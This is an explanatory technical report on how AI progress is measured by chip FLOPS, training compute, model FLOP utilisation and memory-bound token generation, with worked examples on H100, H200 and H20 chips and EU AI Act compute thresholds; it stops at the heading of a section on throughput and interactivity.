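# Measuring AI progress by raw computing speed (FLOPS), tokens per second and useful work

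## What FLOPS is and why it is used to measure AI

FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second, a measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic. A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation. It consists of a string of digits and an exponent, so one format can hold both very large and very small values. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation. Engineers have rated supercomputers in FLOPS for decades, and the unit was easy to adopt for artificial intelligence because running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding. Today chip makers advertise in FLOPS, forecasters plot AI progress against it, and European regulators use a total count of operations to help decide which AI models need extra oversight.

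### A rate and a count

The abbreviation is used for both a rate, FLOP/s, which describes a machine's speed, and a count, FLOP, which describes the total number of operations in a job such as training a particular model. The count equals the rate multiplied by the time, so a chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Researchers sometimes call that amount a petaflop/s-day, which is a count even though its name contains a rate. Published sources sometimes confuse the two. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, a summary for lawyers, describes the computation used to train a model as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which is a unit for a rate, not a total.

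People count floating-point operations in different ways. AI chips multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in one step. Chip makers count this step as two operations, but some researchers count it as one. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a practical guide to compute accounting, this difference causes the most common factor-of-two discrepancy between papers. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a floating-point operation more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". This includes assignments (storing a value), which engineers normally leave out.

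Nor does a chip have a single speed. For the H100, a widely used AI processor, NVIDIA lists figures from 34 trillion FLOP/s, for numbers stored in 64 bits, up to 3,958 trillion for numbers stored in 8 bits, a format called FP8. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less circuitry to multiply, and neural networks tolerate the imprecision well. The top figure also carries an asterisk. According to the footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, it assumes "sparsity", and the speed is half as high without it. Sparsity here means a feature that NVIDIA credits with doubling the standard rate, by skipping multiplications in models whose zeros fall in a regular pattern. An ordinary "dense" model has no such pattern, so the relevant FP8 speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.98 × 10¹⁵. (Confusingly, 1,979 also appears on the datasheet itself, as the asterisked figure for 16-bit numbers.)

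### What a language model does with the operations

A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It reads and writes text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch of text to reduce the model's errors. Inference, the use of the finished model, has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, with a fresh pass through the network for each. The arithmetic per token is about the same in both phases, but decode speed depends heavily on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, as Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains.

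A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token in inference, according to an estimate that most of the field still uses, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter.

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as the forward pass alone, because it adds a backward pass that works out how each parameter contributed to the error. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* uses the chain rule to show that the backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications at every layer, each as large as the forward one. One gives the correction to that layer's parameters, and the other gives the error signal for the layer before it. Together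 they add 4N FLOP per token, which brings training to about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for a run over D tokens.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act calculate training totals for several real models this way. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so its total is 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, so its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 2N rule, though, the smaller model needs less than a sixth as much arithmetic for each token it generates, so a large training total does not imply that a model needs a lot of arithmetic to run.

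In both rules, N must count only the *active* parameters, those used to process a given token. Many current models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, so inference takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. Counting all the parameters would give 1.3 × 10¹². The rules also leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. Attention requires more computation as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model estimates that, for a large model that represents each token as a list of about 8,000 numbers, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined at around 64,000 tokens. It can be ignored for short exchanges, but not for a software agent working through a long codebase.

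### Hardware, effort and ability

People who cite FLOP figures tend to conflate three claims: that FLOP/s measures hardware, that training FLOP measures the effort put into a model, and that either number measures what AI can do.

The claim about hardware is nearly true by definition, once the number format is fixed and the asterisk is accounted for. Chip makers rely on it, and it works well for comparing the arithmetic of two processors. It is less clear that buyers should care most about arithmetic. NVIDIA calls cost per token the most important metric for the cost of running AI, on the same page that lists the H100's speeds.

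Regulators rely mainly on the claim about effort. Training FLOP combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which the European Commission considers reasonably straightforward for developers to estimate. Developers can also know it before training starts because, according to Recital 112 of the AI Act, they allocate computing resources in advance. Instead of counting operations, they can use the Commission's alternative formula, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed in use. For one model, 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, come to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

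Training compute measures one kind of effort, and rules partly determine what counts towards it. If a developer generates 100 non-public synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the computation behind all 100. It leaves out failed research experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. All operations count equally whatever their precision, so an hour of 8-bit training can add twice as much to the total as an hour of 16-bit training on the same chip. The total is still useful because training runs differ by factors of thousands, and the Commission asks only for accuracy within 30 per cent.

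The claim about ability is the one that matters to forecasters, and it is empirical. Its best support comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models of many sizes and tracked their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose over eight orders of magnitude. With the model size chosen well, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. The network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. If that pattern holds, forecasters who can predict how much compute developers will buy can also predict something about the resulting models without knowing much about their designs.

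The slope of the curve depends slightly on how FLOP are counted. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training runs using three counting methods, which differ in whether they include attention and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The fitted exponent ranged from 0.065 to 0.074, a small difference within the range of the data that grows when the curve is extrapolated beyond it.

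A more serious problem is that lower loss doesn't always mean greater ability. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on text descriptions of molecules and tested how well they predicted molecular properties. In the experiment on compute, they took one small model through its data four times. Its loss kept falling, but its performance on the property tasks peaked before the end of the first pass. When they froze the model and trained only a simple readout on top, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of 36 tasks. This is weak evidence about frontier systems, because the model had under 5 million parameters and worked in a narrow field, and larger models did tend to do better. But it does show that additional compute can keep reducing loss without making a model more useful.

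The number of operations used in inference is also an unreliable guide. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a squaring question. It used 1,197 tokens on average and was right 38 per cent of the time. On a longer question that combined a sum with the same squaring, it used 817 tokens and was right 50 per cent of the time.

The AI Act explicitly uses training compute to estimate a model's capabilities. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Recital 111 describes the count as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy. Its counterexample is a model that can only transcribe speech, which isn't general-purpose even though its training took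 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the amount that normally marks a general-purpose model.

### From operations to value

Somebody who pays for AI wants a finished result, and several conversions separate that result from a chip's rated speed. Different professions measure different conversions. He (2025), in *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure*, reviewed the metrics that data-centre engineers, chip designers and economists use and found that each captures only its own domain. He's own framework links them from the electricity grid up to the cost of the service. Whether the customer could use the answer lies beyond it. Carrying the accounting through to that point gives a chain of five factors:

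value per dollar = peak FLOP per dollar × share achieved × tokens per FLOP × accepted results per token × value per result

This equation is an identity. Its units cancel, so it holds whatever the numbers are, and it is useful for showing where a gain or loss occurred. "Share achieved" is the fraction of the chip's rated speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. "Accepted" means the person who wanted the work would take it.

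Suppose someone rents an H100 at $2 an hour, so a dollar buys half an hour. The other figures below are round numbers for illustration. The model needs 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which by the 2N rule means it has about 50 billion active parameters, somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3 has.

| Factor | Assumption | What one dollar has bought so far |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1,800 seconds | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, on paper |
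| Share achieved | 20% | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of useful arithmetic |
| Tokens per FLOP | one token per 10¹¹ FLOP | about 7 million tokens |
| Accepted results per token | 500,000 tokens per attempt, 50% success | about 7 accepted results |
| Value per result | whatever the buyer would pay | about 7 times that amount |

Each accepted result costs about 14 cents of chip time, not counting the cost of checking the work. Doubling any one factor turns seven results into fourteen, or makes the seven worth twice as much. A chip twice as fast at the same rent would double the number of results, as would software that raised the share achieved to 40 per cent, a model with half the active parameters and the same success rate, or an agent that needed 250,000 tokens per attempt instead of 500,000. Only the faster chip would show up in FLOP/s. If the first four factors each improved by 50 per cent, a dollar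 would buy about five times as many results, but chip speed would have risen by only 50 per cent.

The factors can affect one another. Halving the size of a model may also lower its success rate, and letting an agent use more tokens may raise it. Some factors also have an upper limit, so a success rate of 50 per cent can double only once. The share achieved is the chip's measured output divided by its peak figure, so a higher peak figure means a lower share. Anyone who starts from Nvidia's asterisked peak of 3,958 trillion FLOP/s will seem to get fourteen results per dollar, until they measure the chip's output and find that the share achieved is 10 per cent.

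Even peak FLOP per dollar depends only partly on the hardware. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, rental prices for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 to between $2.00 and $2.70 in March 2026, so a dollar bought fewer operations on the same chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand for AI services. By October 2026 the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour and an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the transaction price, the seven results become five.

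The table's most doubtful assumption is that the chip runs at 20 per cent of peak. NVIDIA cites a benchmark from April 2026 in which an H100 served GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for about $0.09 per million tokens, or 11 million tokens per dollar. GPT-OSS-120B activates only about 5 billion parameters per token, a tenth of what the table assumes, so at $2 an hour and 20 per cent of peak, a dollar should have bought around 70 million tokens, ten times the 7 million above. The benchmark figure implies that the chip delivered about 3 per cent of its rated FP8 speed.

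## Why chips do less work than their rated speed

A chip's rated speed is how much arithmetic it could do per second if nothing ever delayed it. In practice something nearly always does, so an H100 can deliver only 3 per cent of its rated speed without being faulty.

### What a peak figure counts

Chip makers calculate a chip's peak speed without running a program. They multiply the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can finish per clock tick, then by the ticks per second. The RTX 4090, a graphics card NVIDIA released in 2022, has 16,384 general-purpose units running at up to 2.52 billion ticks a second. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per tick, so the peak is about 83 trillion FLOP/s. A program can reach that speed only if every unit starts new work on every tick, with its inputs already available.

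AI chips also contain specialised units for multiplying matrices, which have a separate peak speed for each number format. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives dense ratings for the B200, NVIDIA's successor to the H100, of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. The 4-bit rating is 9,000 trillion. At 16 bits, the B200 is rated 2.3 times as fast as the H100, which is rated at 989 trillion. Comparing the B200's 4-bit rating with the H100's 16-bit rating gives a ninefold improvement, but a factor of four comes from the shorter numbers.

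Developers can't always use a chip's fastest number format. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model mostly with 16-bit numbers and used 32-bit numbers for the steps most sensitive to rounding, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The chips' higher speed ratings for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers therefore didn't apply to that run.

Ratings based on sparsity need a further correction. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 GB200 chips at 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides this by 72, then by two to get the dense speed, which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

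The sparse figure requires two zeros in every group of four values. NVIDIA first offered this for a model's weights in Ampere, the generation before the H100. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that nobody used it. Developers would have had to set half the weights in each group to zero and retrain the model.

NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips can apply the same pattern to activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, so developers don't have to retrain the model. In attention, the chip computes all the scores that compare tokens with one another, keeps two out of every four, and uses only those in the next steps. Discarding half the scores could make the model's answers worse, and Ibarra and colleagues found that NVIDIA had published no data on accuracy. The early Rubin speed tests they reviewed didn't appear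 to use the feature.

Rubin chips have two speed ratings for the same number format. In August 2026 NVIDIA put the 4-bit speed of 40,000 Rubin chips at up to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for inference and 1.4 × 10²¹ for training, or 50 × 10¹⁵ and 35 × 10¹⁵ per chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026), these figures are estimates, and real workloads would probably achieve much less.

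### Model FLOP utilisation

The usual measure of the share achieved is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Developers can calculate model FLOPS utilisation (MFU) from the model's design and how fast it processes text, without instruments on the chip. MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains, GPU utilisation can stay high while MFU falls if the chip is busy moving data.

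Reflection published everything needed to work out the figure for Beam:

- Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Reflection used 6,144 GB300 chips, each with a dense 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds. At full speed they would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Dividing the first total by the second gives an MFU of 12.8 per cent.

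Reflection itself reports 21 per cent for the periods when the run was going smoothly. Including the slow periods after restarts lowers the average to 18 per cent. The job made lasting progress for only 77 per cent of the time it had the chips, which lowers the figure to 13.9 per cent. The cluster was busy with other things for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, which accounts for the rest of the gap. Readers of a technical report therefore need to know which hours its "MFU" figure covers.

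The count of operations in the numerator varies too. Reflection leaves out the core arithmetic of attention, which it puts at about 2 per cent of the total in Beam's main training run. The formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, includes attention. The choice matters more for the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, which read 8,192 tokens at a time, because attention makes up 22 per cent of its count. That paper also divides the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, so its MFU can exceed 100 per cent.

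### What developers have measured

In 2024 Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) still uses that range to estimate how long other training jobs will take. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises engineers to aim for more than 40 per cent.

Many newer figures are lower. Fan and colleagues at Amazon measured eight publicly available models before and after an AI agent tuned the training software's settings. *Neurograf v1* (2026) and *EngGPT2* (2026) report on smaller language-model projects, and *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports on a recommendation system. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, citing a person who saw an internal memo, gives a figure for xAI, which has around 500,000 NVIDIA chips.

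| Training job | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters | 4 H100s | 48–52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, at Amazon | 64 H100s | 36.4%, then 46.0% after tuning |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at Meta | H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at Amazon | 128 B200s | 22.2%, then 23.7% |
| EngGPT2, main training | A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Beam, main training | 6,144 GB300s | 21% when steady, 12.8% over the whole run |
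| xAI | about 500,000 | about 11% |
| GLM-4.5, at Amazon | 128 B200s | 7.2%, then 9.7% |
| MiniMax-M2, at Amazon | 64 B200s | 3.2%, then 8.5% |
| Recommendation model | 6 A800s | 1.4% |

A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors had trouble passing 40 per cent, but that 11 per cent was "appallingly low".

Training on longer texts lowers the figure further. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7 per cent when Reflection trained it on contexts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7 per cent at 512,000. Some of that drop may come from how Reflection calculates MFU, since its formula doesn't count the extra attention computation that longer contexts require.

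### Where the rest goes

Arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory, especially when a model is writing its reply. The recommendation model in the table is an extreme case among training jobs because it consists mostly of large tables of stored values, and only a small part of it does dense arithmetic.

Chips also lose time waiting for each other, because a large model has to run across many chips that exchange partial results at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead of one common form of this traffic at 10 to 15 per cent with 64 chips. It also says that scattering a job at random around a 512-chip cluster can congest the network and make the job two to three times slower. Mixture-of-experts models add further traffic, because each token must travel to whichever chips hold the blocks it needs. When the tuning agent at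 Amazon tried a layout for GLM-4.5 that sent this traffic between machines, training ran about 38 per cent slower than with the best layout it had found.

Poorly fitted software can slow chips down as much as the network does. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 36.4 to 46.0 per cent of rated speed on the same 64 chips, mostly from changing how the chips divided up the text and switching to a faster attention routine. After those changes the chips spent 98.5 per cent of each step computing, yet they still did less than half their rated work, because computing time includes steps that can't use the fast matrix units and moments when those units are short of data. MiniMax-M2 improved more, from 895 to 2,365 tokens per second per chip, but its original settings came from a different kind of training on twice as many chips. Those settings kept some of the data structures used in training in the host computer's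 slower memory.

Reflection found a similar problem in Beam's software. One routine occupied so much of each chip that the communication software couldn't run alongside it, and replacing that routine cut the time per step by 10 per cent.

Chips also lose time to breakdowns. Beam's main training run stopped and recovered 103 times, about once every five hours. A typical recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90 per cent of normal speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had regained its speed. Reflection set aside eight of the 72 chips in each rack, partly as spares that ran less important work in the meantime. Fixes to the checkpoints, alerts and fault detection raised the share of productive time from 73 to 92 per cent for the last fifth of the run.

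Training work comes in bursts, according to The Information, and chip usage drops while researchers study one result and decide what to try next.

Data centres also lose electricity. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* warns that only about 60 per cent of the power a data centre draws may turn into useful AI work. In a separate technical post, NVIDIA breaks this down by starting with a 100-megawatt site and subtracting 20 megawatts for facility overhead, 10 for losses in the racks, and 10 for failures, restarts and saving progress. These round numbers are illustrative, not measured, and both posts promote NVIDIA's own power-management products. The 60 per cent is the share of power available to the AI workload, regardless of how much arithmetic the chips do with it. Multiplying it by Beam's 12.8 per cent would count the failures and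 restarts twice.

### Equal operations, unequal times

MFU is an average over a whole job, and the number of operations predicts running time much less closely for the individual layers of a network. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, studied this relation in convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition. They replicated an earlier study by Asperti and colleagues, using an RTX 4090 instead of the original Quadro T2000 laptop chip.

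A convolutional layer slides a small square filter across an image and does the same kind of calculation at every position. Its operation count is

FLOP = 2 × K² × C_in × C_out × W × H

where K is the width of the filter, W and H are the dimensions of the image, and C_in and C_out are the numbers of channels, or values stored for each position, going in and coming out. Because the count is a product, an experimenter can enlarge one factor, shrink another and keep the total the same. Barba Roque and Cruz did this in three experiments and increased the count in four others, timing each layer 2,000 times and taking the average.

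Layers with equal operation counts took different amounts of time, so the count alone didn't determine running time. Layers with large images and few channels were faster than layers with small images and many channels, because a chip can work on many positions at once. When the filter grew and the image shrank to keep the count equal, the time rose roughly with the square of the filter's width. There were also odd jumps. At one point the time for a layer with 150 channels fell from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds, making it faster than a layer with 100 channels and less than half the operations. In another experiment, layers ran 17 to 20 per cent faster when their number of output channels was a multiple of four, so adding a channel could reduce the running time.

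Asperti and colleagues proposed a correction, α-FLOPs, which multiplies the operation count by a factor that depends on the sizes of the image and the filter, with constants fitted to the chip. On the RTX 4090 it was accurate to within about 5 per cent in one experiment that traded image size against channels. Elsewhere it mostly underestimated, by about half when the image got wider. The factor doesn't include the number of channels, which had a large effect on the newer chip. The replication may account for some of the error, because the original team hadn't released its timing code or the data behind its fit, and Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess how to reproduce them.

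Based on its units and clock speed, the RTX 4090 should be about 23 times as fast as the Quadro T2000, but it ran the layers only about ten times as fast. Differences in software could explain part of that gap.

These results apply only partly to language models. Language models repeat a small number of large matrix multiplications, so their designers can choose dimensions that suit the chip. Reflection, for example, cut one dimension of Beam's attention step from 256 to 128, largely because the available software handled 128 better, and saw no loss of quality.

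### Is utilisation stable enough to ignore?

Despite these losses, FLOP/s can still be used to compare chips or companies if they all lose about the same share of their rated speed. If everyone gets about 40 per cent, a company with twice the rated speed still does twice the work. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* relies on this assumption when it applies the range Meta measured on H100s to training jobs on several kinds of NVIDIA chip.

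The reply is strongest when skilled teams train similar models. Neurograf's mid-sized models all had MFUs within a few percentage points of each other, and MFU stayed roughly constant during each run. Results for Llama 3.1 405B suggest that MFU is also somewhat stable between generations of chips. Amazon began at 22.2 per cent on B200s, but Fan and colleagues say their software reached only 58 to 60 per cent of the speed the vendor had published for the same settings. If the vendor counted operations in the same way, its MFU was 37 or 38 per cent, close to Meta's result on H100s.

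The reply is much weaker when the models or operators differ. The language-model figures in the table range from 3.2 to 52 per cent, a factor of 16. At 11 per cent, xAI's 500,000 chips do as much of this arithmetic as 140,000 similar chips would at 40 per cent. A forecaster who knew how many chips Reflection had used and for how long, and assumed Meta's 40 per cent, would have overestimated Beam's training compute threefold. A threefold error hardly matters when comparing training runs across their full range, but it could easily reverse the order of two companies with similar numbers of chips.

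A low MFU doesn't necessarily mean waste. After tuning, MiniMax-M2 had an MFU of 8.5 per cent and processed 2,365 tokens per second on each B200. Llama 3.1 405B, also on B200s, had an MFU of 23.7 per cent and processed 422 tokens per second on each chip. Because MiniMax-M2 is a mixture-of-experts model, each chip processed more than five times as many tokens while doing less arithmetic.

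## How a chip produces tokens and why memory often sets the speed

An H100 serving a language model at 3 per cent of its rated computing speed may be unable to go faster, because it has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. For a single user, this reading takes hundreds of times longer than the arithmetic.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user sends a 2,000-token prompt to a model with 70 billion parameters and gets a 200-token reply. Each parameter is an 8-bit number, which takes up one byte, so the model fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

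In prefill, the chip can apply each parameter it reads to all 2,000 tokens. The arithmetic takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by the 2N rule, or 0.14 seconds at the H100's full 8-bit speed. NVIDIA gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so reading the 70 GB of parameters takes only 0.02 seconds, and arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

Prefill also creates the KV cache, which stores two sets of numbers, the "keys" and "values", for every token at each layer. Later tokens need these for attention. Without the cache, the chip would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

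Decode is slower because the model can't start on a token until it has generated the previous one. For every token of the reply, the chip reads all 70 GB again, plus the cache, because the small, fast storage next to its arithmetic units can't hold the model between passes. Each token takes 0.02 seconds of reading and 0.00007 seconds of arithmetic. The whole reply takes about 4.2 seconds, thirty times as long as prefill, though it has a tenth as many tokens as the prompt.

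In this calculation, decode therefore takes about 300 times as long per token as prefill. *SARATHI* (2023) measured a ratio of up to 200 with one user.

### The roofline model

Engineers describe this limit with the roofline model. They first work out a job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The fastest the chip can then go is

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of F and W × arithmetic intensity

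where F is the chip's peak FLOP/s and W is its memory bandwidth. On a graph, speed rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the peak, then stays flat, like one side of a roof. The corner, or ridge point, is at F ÷ W. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, puts it at about 590 FLOP per byte for the H100. Decode for one user is nowhere near that, at one or two FLOP per byte according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The same survey notes that the ridge point rose between NVIDIA's A100 and the H100, because arithmetic sped up more than memory did. More decode work therefore falls on the sloping part of the roof.

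A chip can raise the intensity by serving several users at once, because it can read a parameter once and use it for everyone's next token. Take a dense model with N parameters of b bytes each and a batch of B users, and leave out the KV cache for now. One decode step, which gives every user one token, requires:

- 2NB operations, which take 2NB/F seconds;
- reading Nb bytes, which takes Nb/W seconds however many users there are.

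The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the step takes at least as long as the larger of the two. They are equal when

B = Fb/(2W)

Memory sets the speed at batch sizes below this crossover, and arithmetic sets it above. Because N cancels out, the crossover is the same for small and large dense models.

The table shows the formulas' results for the 70-billion-parameter model on three chips. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the H200 has the same arithmetic ratings as the H100 but faster and larger memory. The H20 is a reduced version that NVIDIA made for export to China, and its figures come from Liu.

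| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed, dense (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 141 | 96 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 48 | 69 | 57 |
| Share of peak FLOP/s in use with one user | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Crossover batch (users) | 295 | 206 | 37 |
| Highest total tokens per second | 14,100 | 14,100 | 2,100 |

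The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's FLOP/s, yet it should generate tokens faster for a single user. The H100's higher FLOP/s makes it faster only with more than about 44 users. By then the H20 has reached its limit of 2,100 tokens per second, while the H100's total speed is still rising as users are added.

These are upper bounds. When Liu tested a cluster of H20s, they reached 81 per cent of their rated bandwidth and 89 per cent of their rated 8-bit arithmetic. Liu recommends judging decode by the share of memory bandwidth in use, since MFU is bound to look bad. The two are related:

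MFU ÷ share of bandwidth in use = arithmetic intensity ÷ ridge point

One decode job that Liu analysed has an intensity of 11 FLOP per byte, and the H20's ridge point is 74. If the H20 uses 80 per cent of its bandwidth, which is close to the practical limit, its MFU is 12 per cent. The H100's ridge point is 590, so its MFU on the same job would be 1.5 per cent at the same bandwidth utilisation.

### What long contexts add

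The KV cache changes these results a great deal, and its size depends on the model's design. In the settings NVIDIA published for testing Llama 2 70B, the model has 80 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, so the cache holds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token, or about 0.16 megabytes at 8 bits each.

If each user has a context of S tokens and each token takes up k bytes, the reading time per step becomes

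(Nb + BSk)/W

On an H200, 32 users with 8,000 tokens each need a combined cache of 42 GB. This raises the amount of data the chip reads per step from 70 GB to 112 GB, so each user's speed drops from 69 tokens per second to 43. A single H100 doesn't have enough memory to serve the same 32 users.

Batching doesn't reduce the cache reading, because each user has a separate cache. On the H100, each extra user adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic per step, enough time for the chip to read the cache for about 1,450 tokens. If users' contexts are longer than that, each new user adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so arithmetic never becomes the limit, however large the batch. The crossover at 295 users therefore exists only for short conversations.

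A single H100 couldn't hold 295 conversations of useful length anyway. Loading the model leaves 10 GB of memory, enough to cache about 61,000 tokens, or roughly 200 per user. Operators usually spread large models over several chips, partly to make room for the cache. A software agent can use up that room quickly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test based on recordings of coding agents, in which the median input is 140,000 tokens and takes 23 GB of cache at 0.16 MB per token.

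Developers have changed attention so that it reads less from memory. DeepSeek's sparse attention reads only a selection of the earlier tokens, but Liu points out that it still has to store them all. Liu calculated how many 8,000-token requests a DeepSeek-style model with 671 billion parameters could handle at once on sixteen H20s. Memory would run out at about 70 requests if the cache were copied to every chip, and at about 644 if the requests were divided among the chips.

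Kimi K3, a Chinese model, goes further and replaces the growing cache in most layers with a fixed-size record. SemiAnalysis explains that the saving is smaller in practice because serving software keeps copies of the record along the way, so it can reuse earlier work when a user continues a conversation. One popular program saves a copy every 32,000 tokens, so storage still grows with the text.

### The H100 and H200 in published tests

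The H100 and H200 differ almost only in memory, so comparing them is a good test of whether memory sets the speed. The H200 would be 43 per cent faster if speed depended only on memory bandwidth, and no faster if it depended only on arithmetic.

| Test | Conditions | H200's lead |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's product page, Llama 2 70B | 8 users on the H100, 32 on the H200 | 90% |
| MLPerf, March 2024, Llama 2 70B | both chips limited to 700 watts | up to 28% |
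| SemiAnalysis, Llama 3.3 70B | 38 tokens per second per user | 79% |
| SemiAnalysis, Llama 3.3 70B | 58 tokens per second per user | 115% |
| SemiAnalysis, Llama 3.3 70B | 78 tokens per second per user | 112% |

The H200 is faster every time, but never by close to 43 per cent, so neither FLOP/s nor bandwidth alone predicts the results well.

NVIDIA's comparison shows why memory capacity matters. It used one chip of each kind, prompts of about 2,000 tokens and replies of 128. With eight users on each chip, the formulas above give the H200 a lead of only about 27 per cent, because prefill takes part of the time and runs equally fast on both. With 32 users on the H200 and eight still on the H100, the calculated lead rises to about 130 per cent. The H100 can't fit 32 users, because they need 11 GB of cache and it has only 10 GB free. Most of the advertised gain therefore comes from having room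 for a larger batch.

Capacity is also the most likely reason for the H200's large leads in SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, where users send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. One H200 has 71 GB free for the cache, seven times as much as an H100, so operators can use fewer chips per copy of the model or serve more users with each copy. The throughput listed in this test evidently includes prompt tokens as well as the tokens users receive. At 38 tokens per second per user, the H100 system had about 20 users, who together received about 760 tokens per second, but its listed throughput is 1,848 tokens per second per chip.

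The H200's lead was smallest on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA says its H200 run was limited by arithmetic, not by bandwidth or communication. The larger memory still helped, because each chip could hold the whole model and didn't have to exchange partial results with others. NVIDIA also submitted a run with the H200's power limit raised to 1,000 watts, which increased the lead to 43 and 45 per cent in the benchmark's two scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT* reported the 45 per cent lead and attributed much of it to memory. Part of that lead came from the extra power, so it doesn't cleanly confirm the bandwidth prediction.

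### Throughput and interactivity

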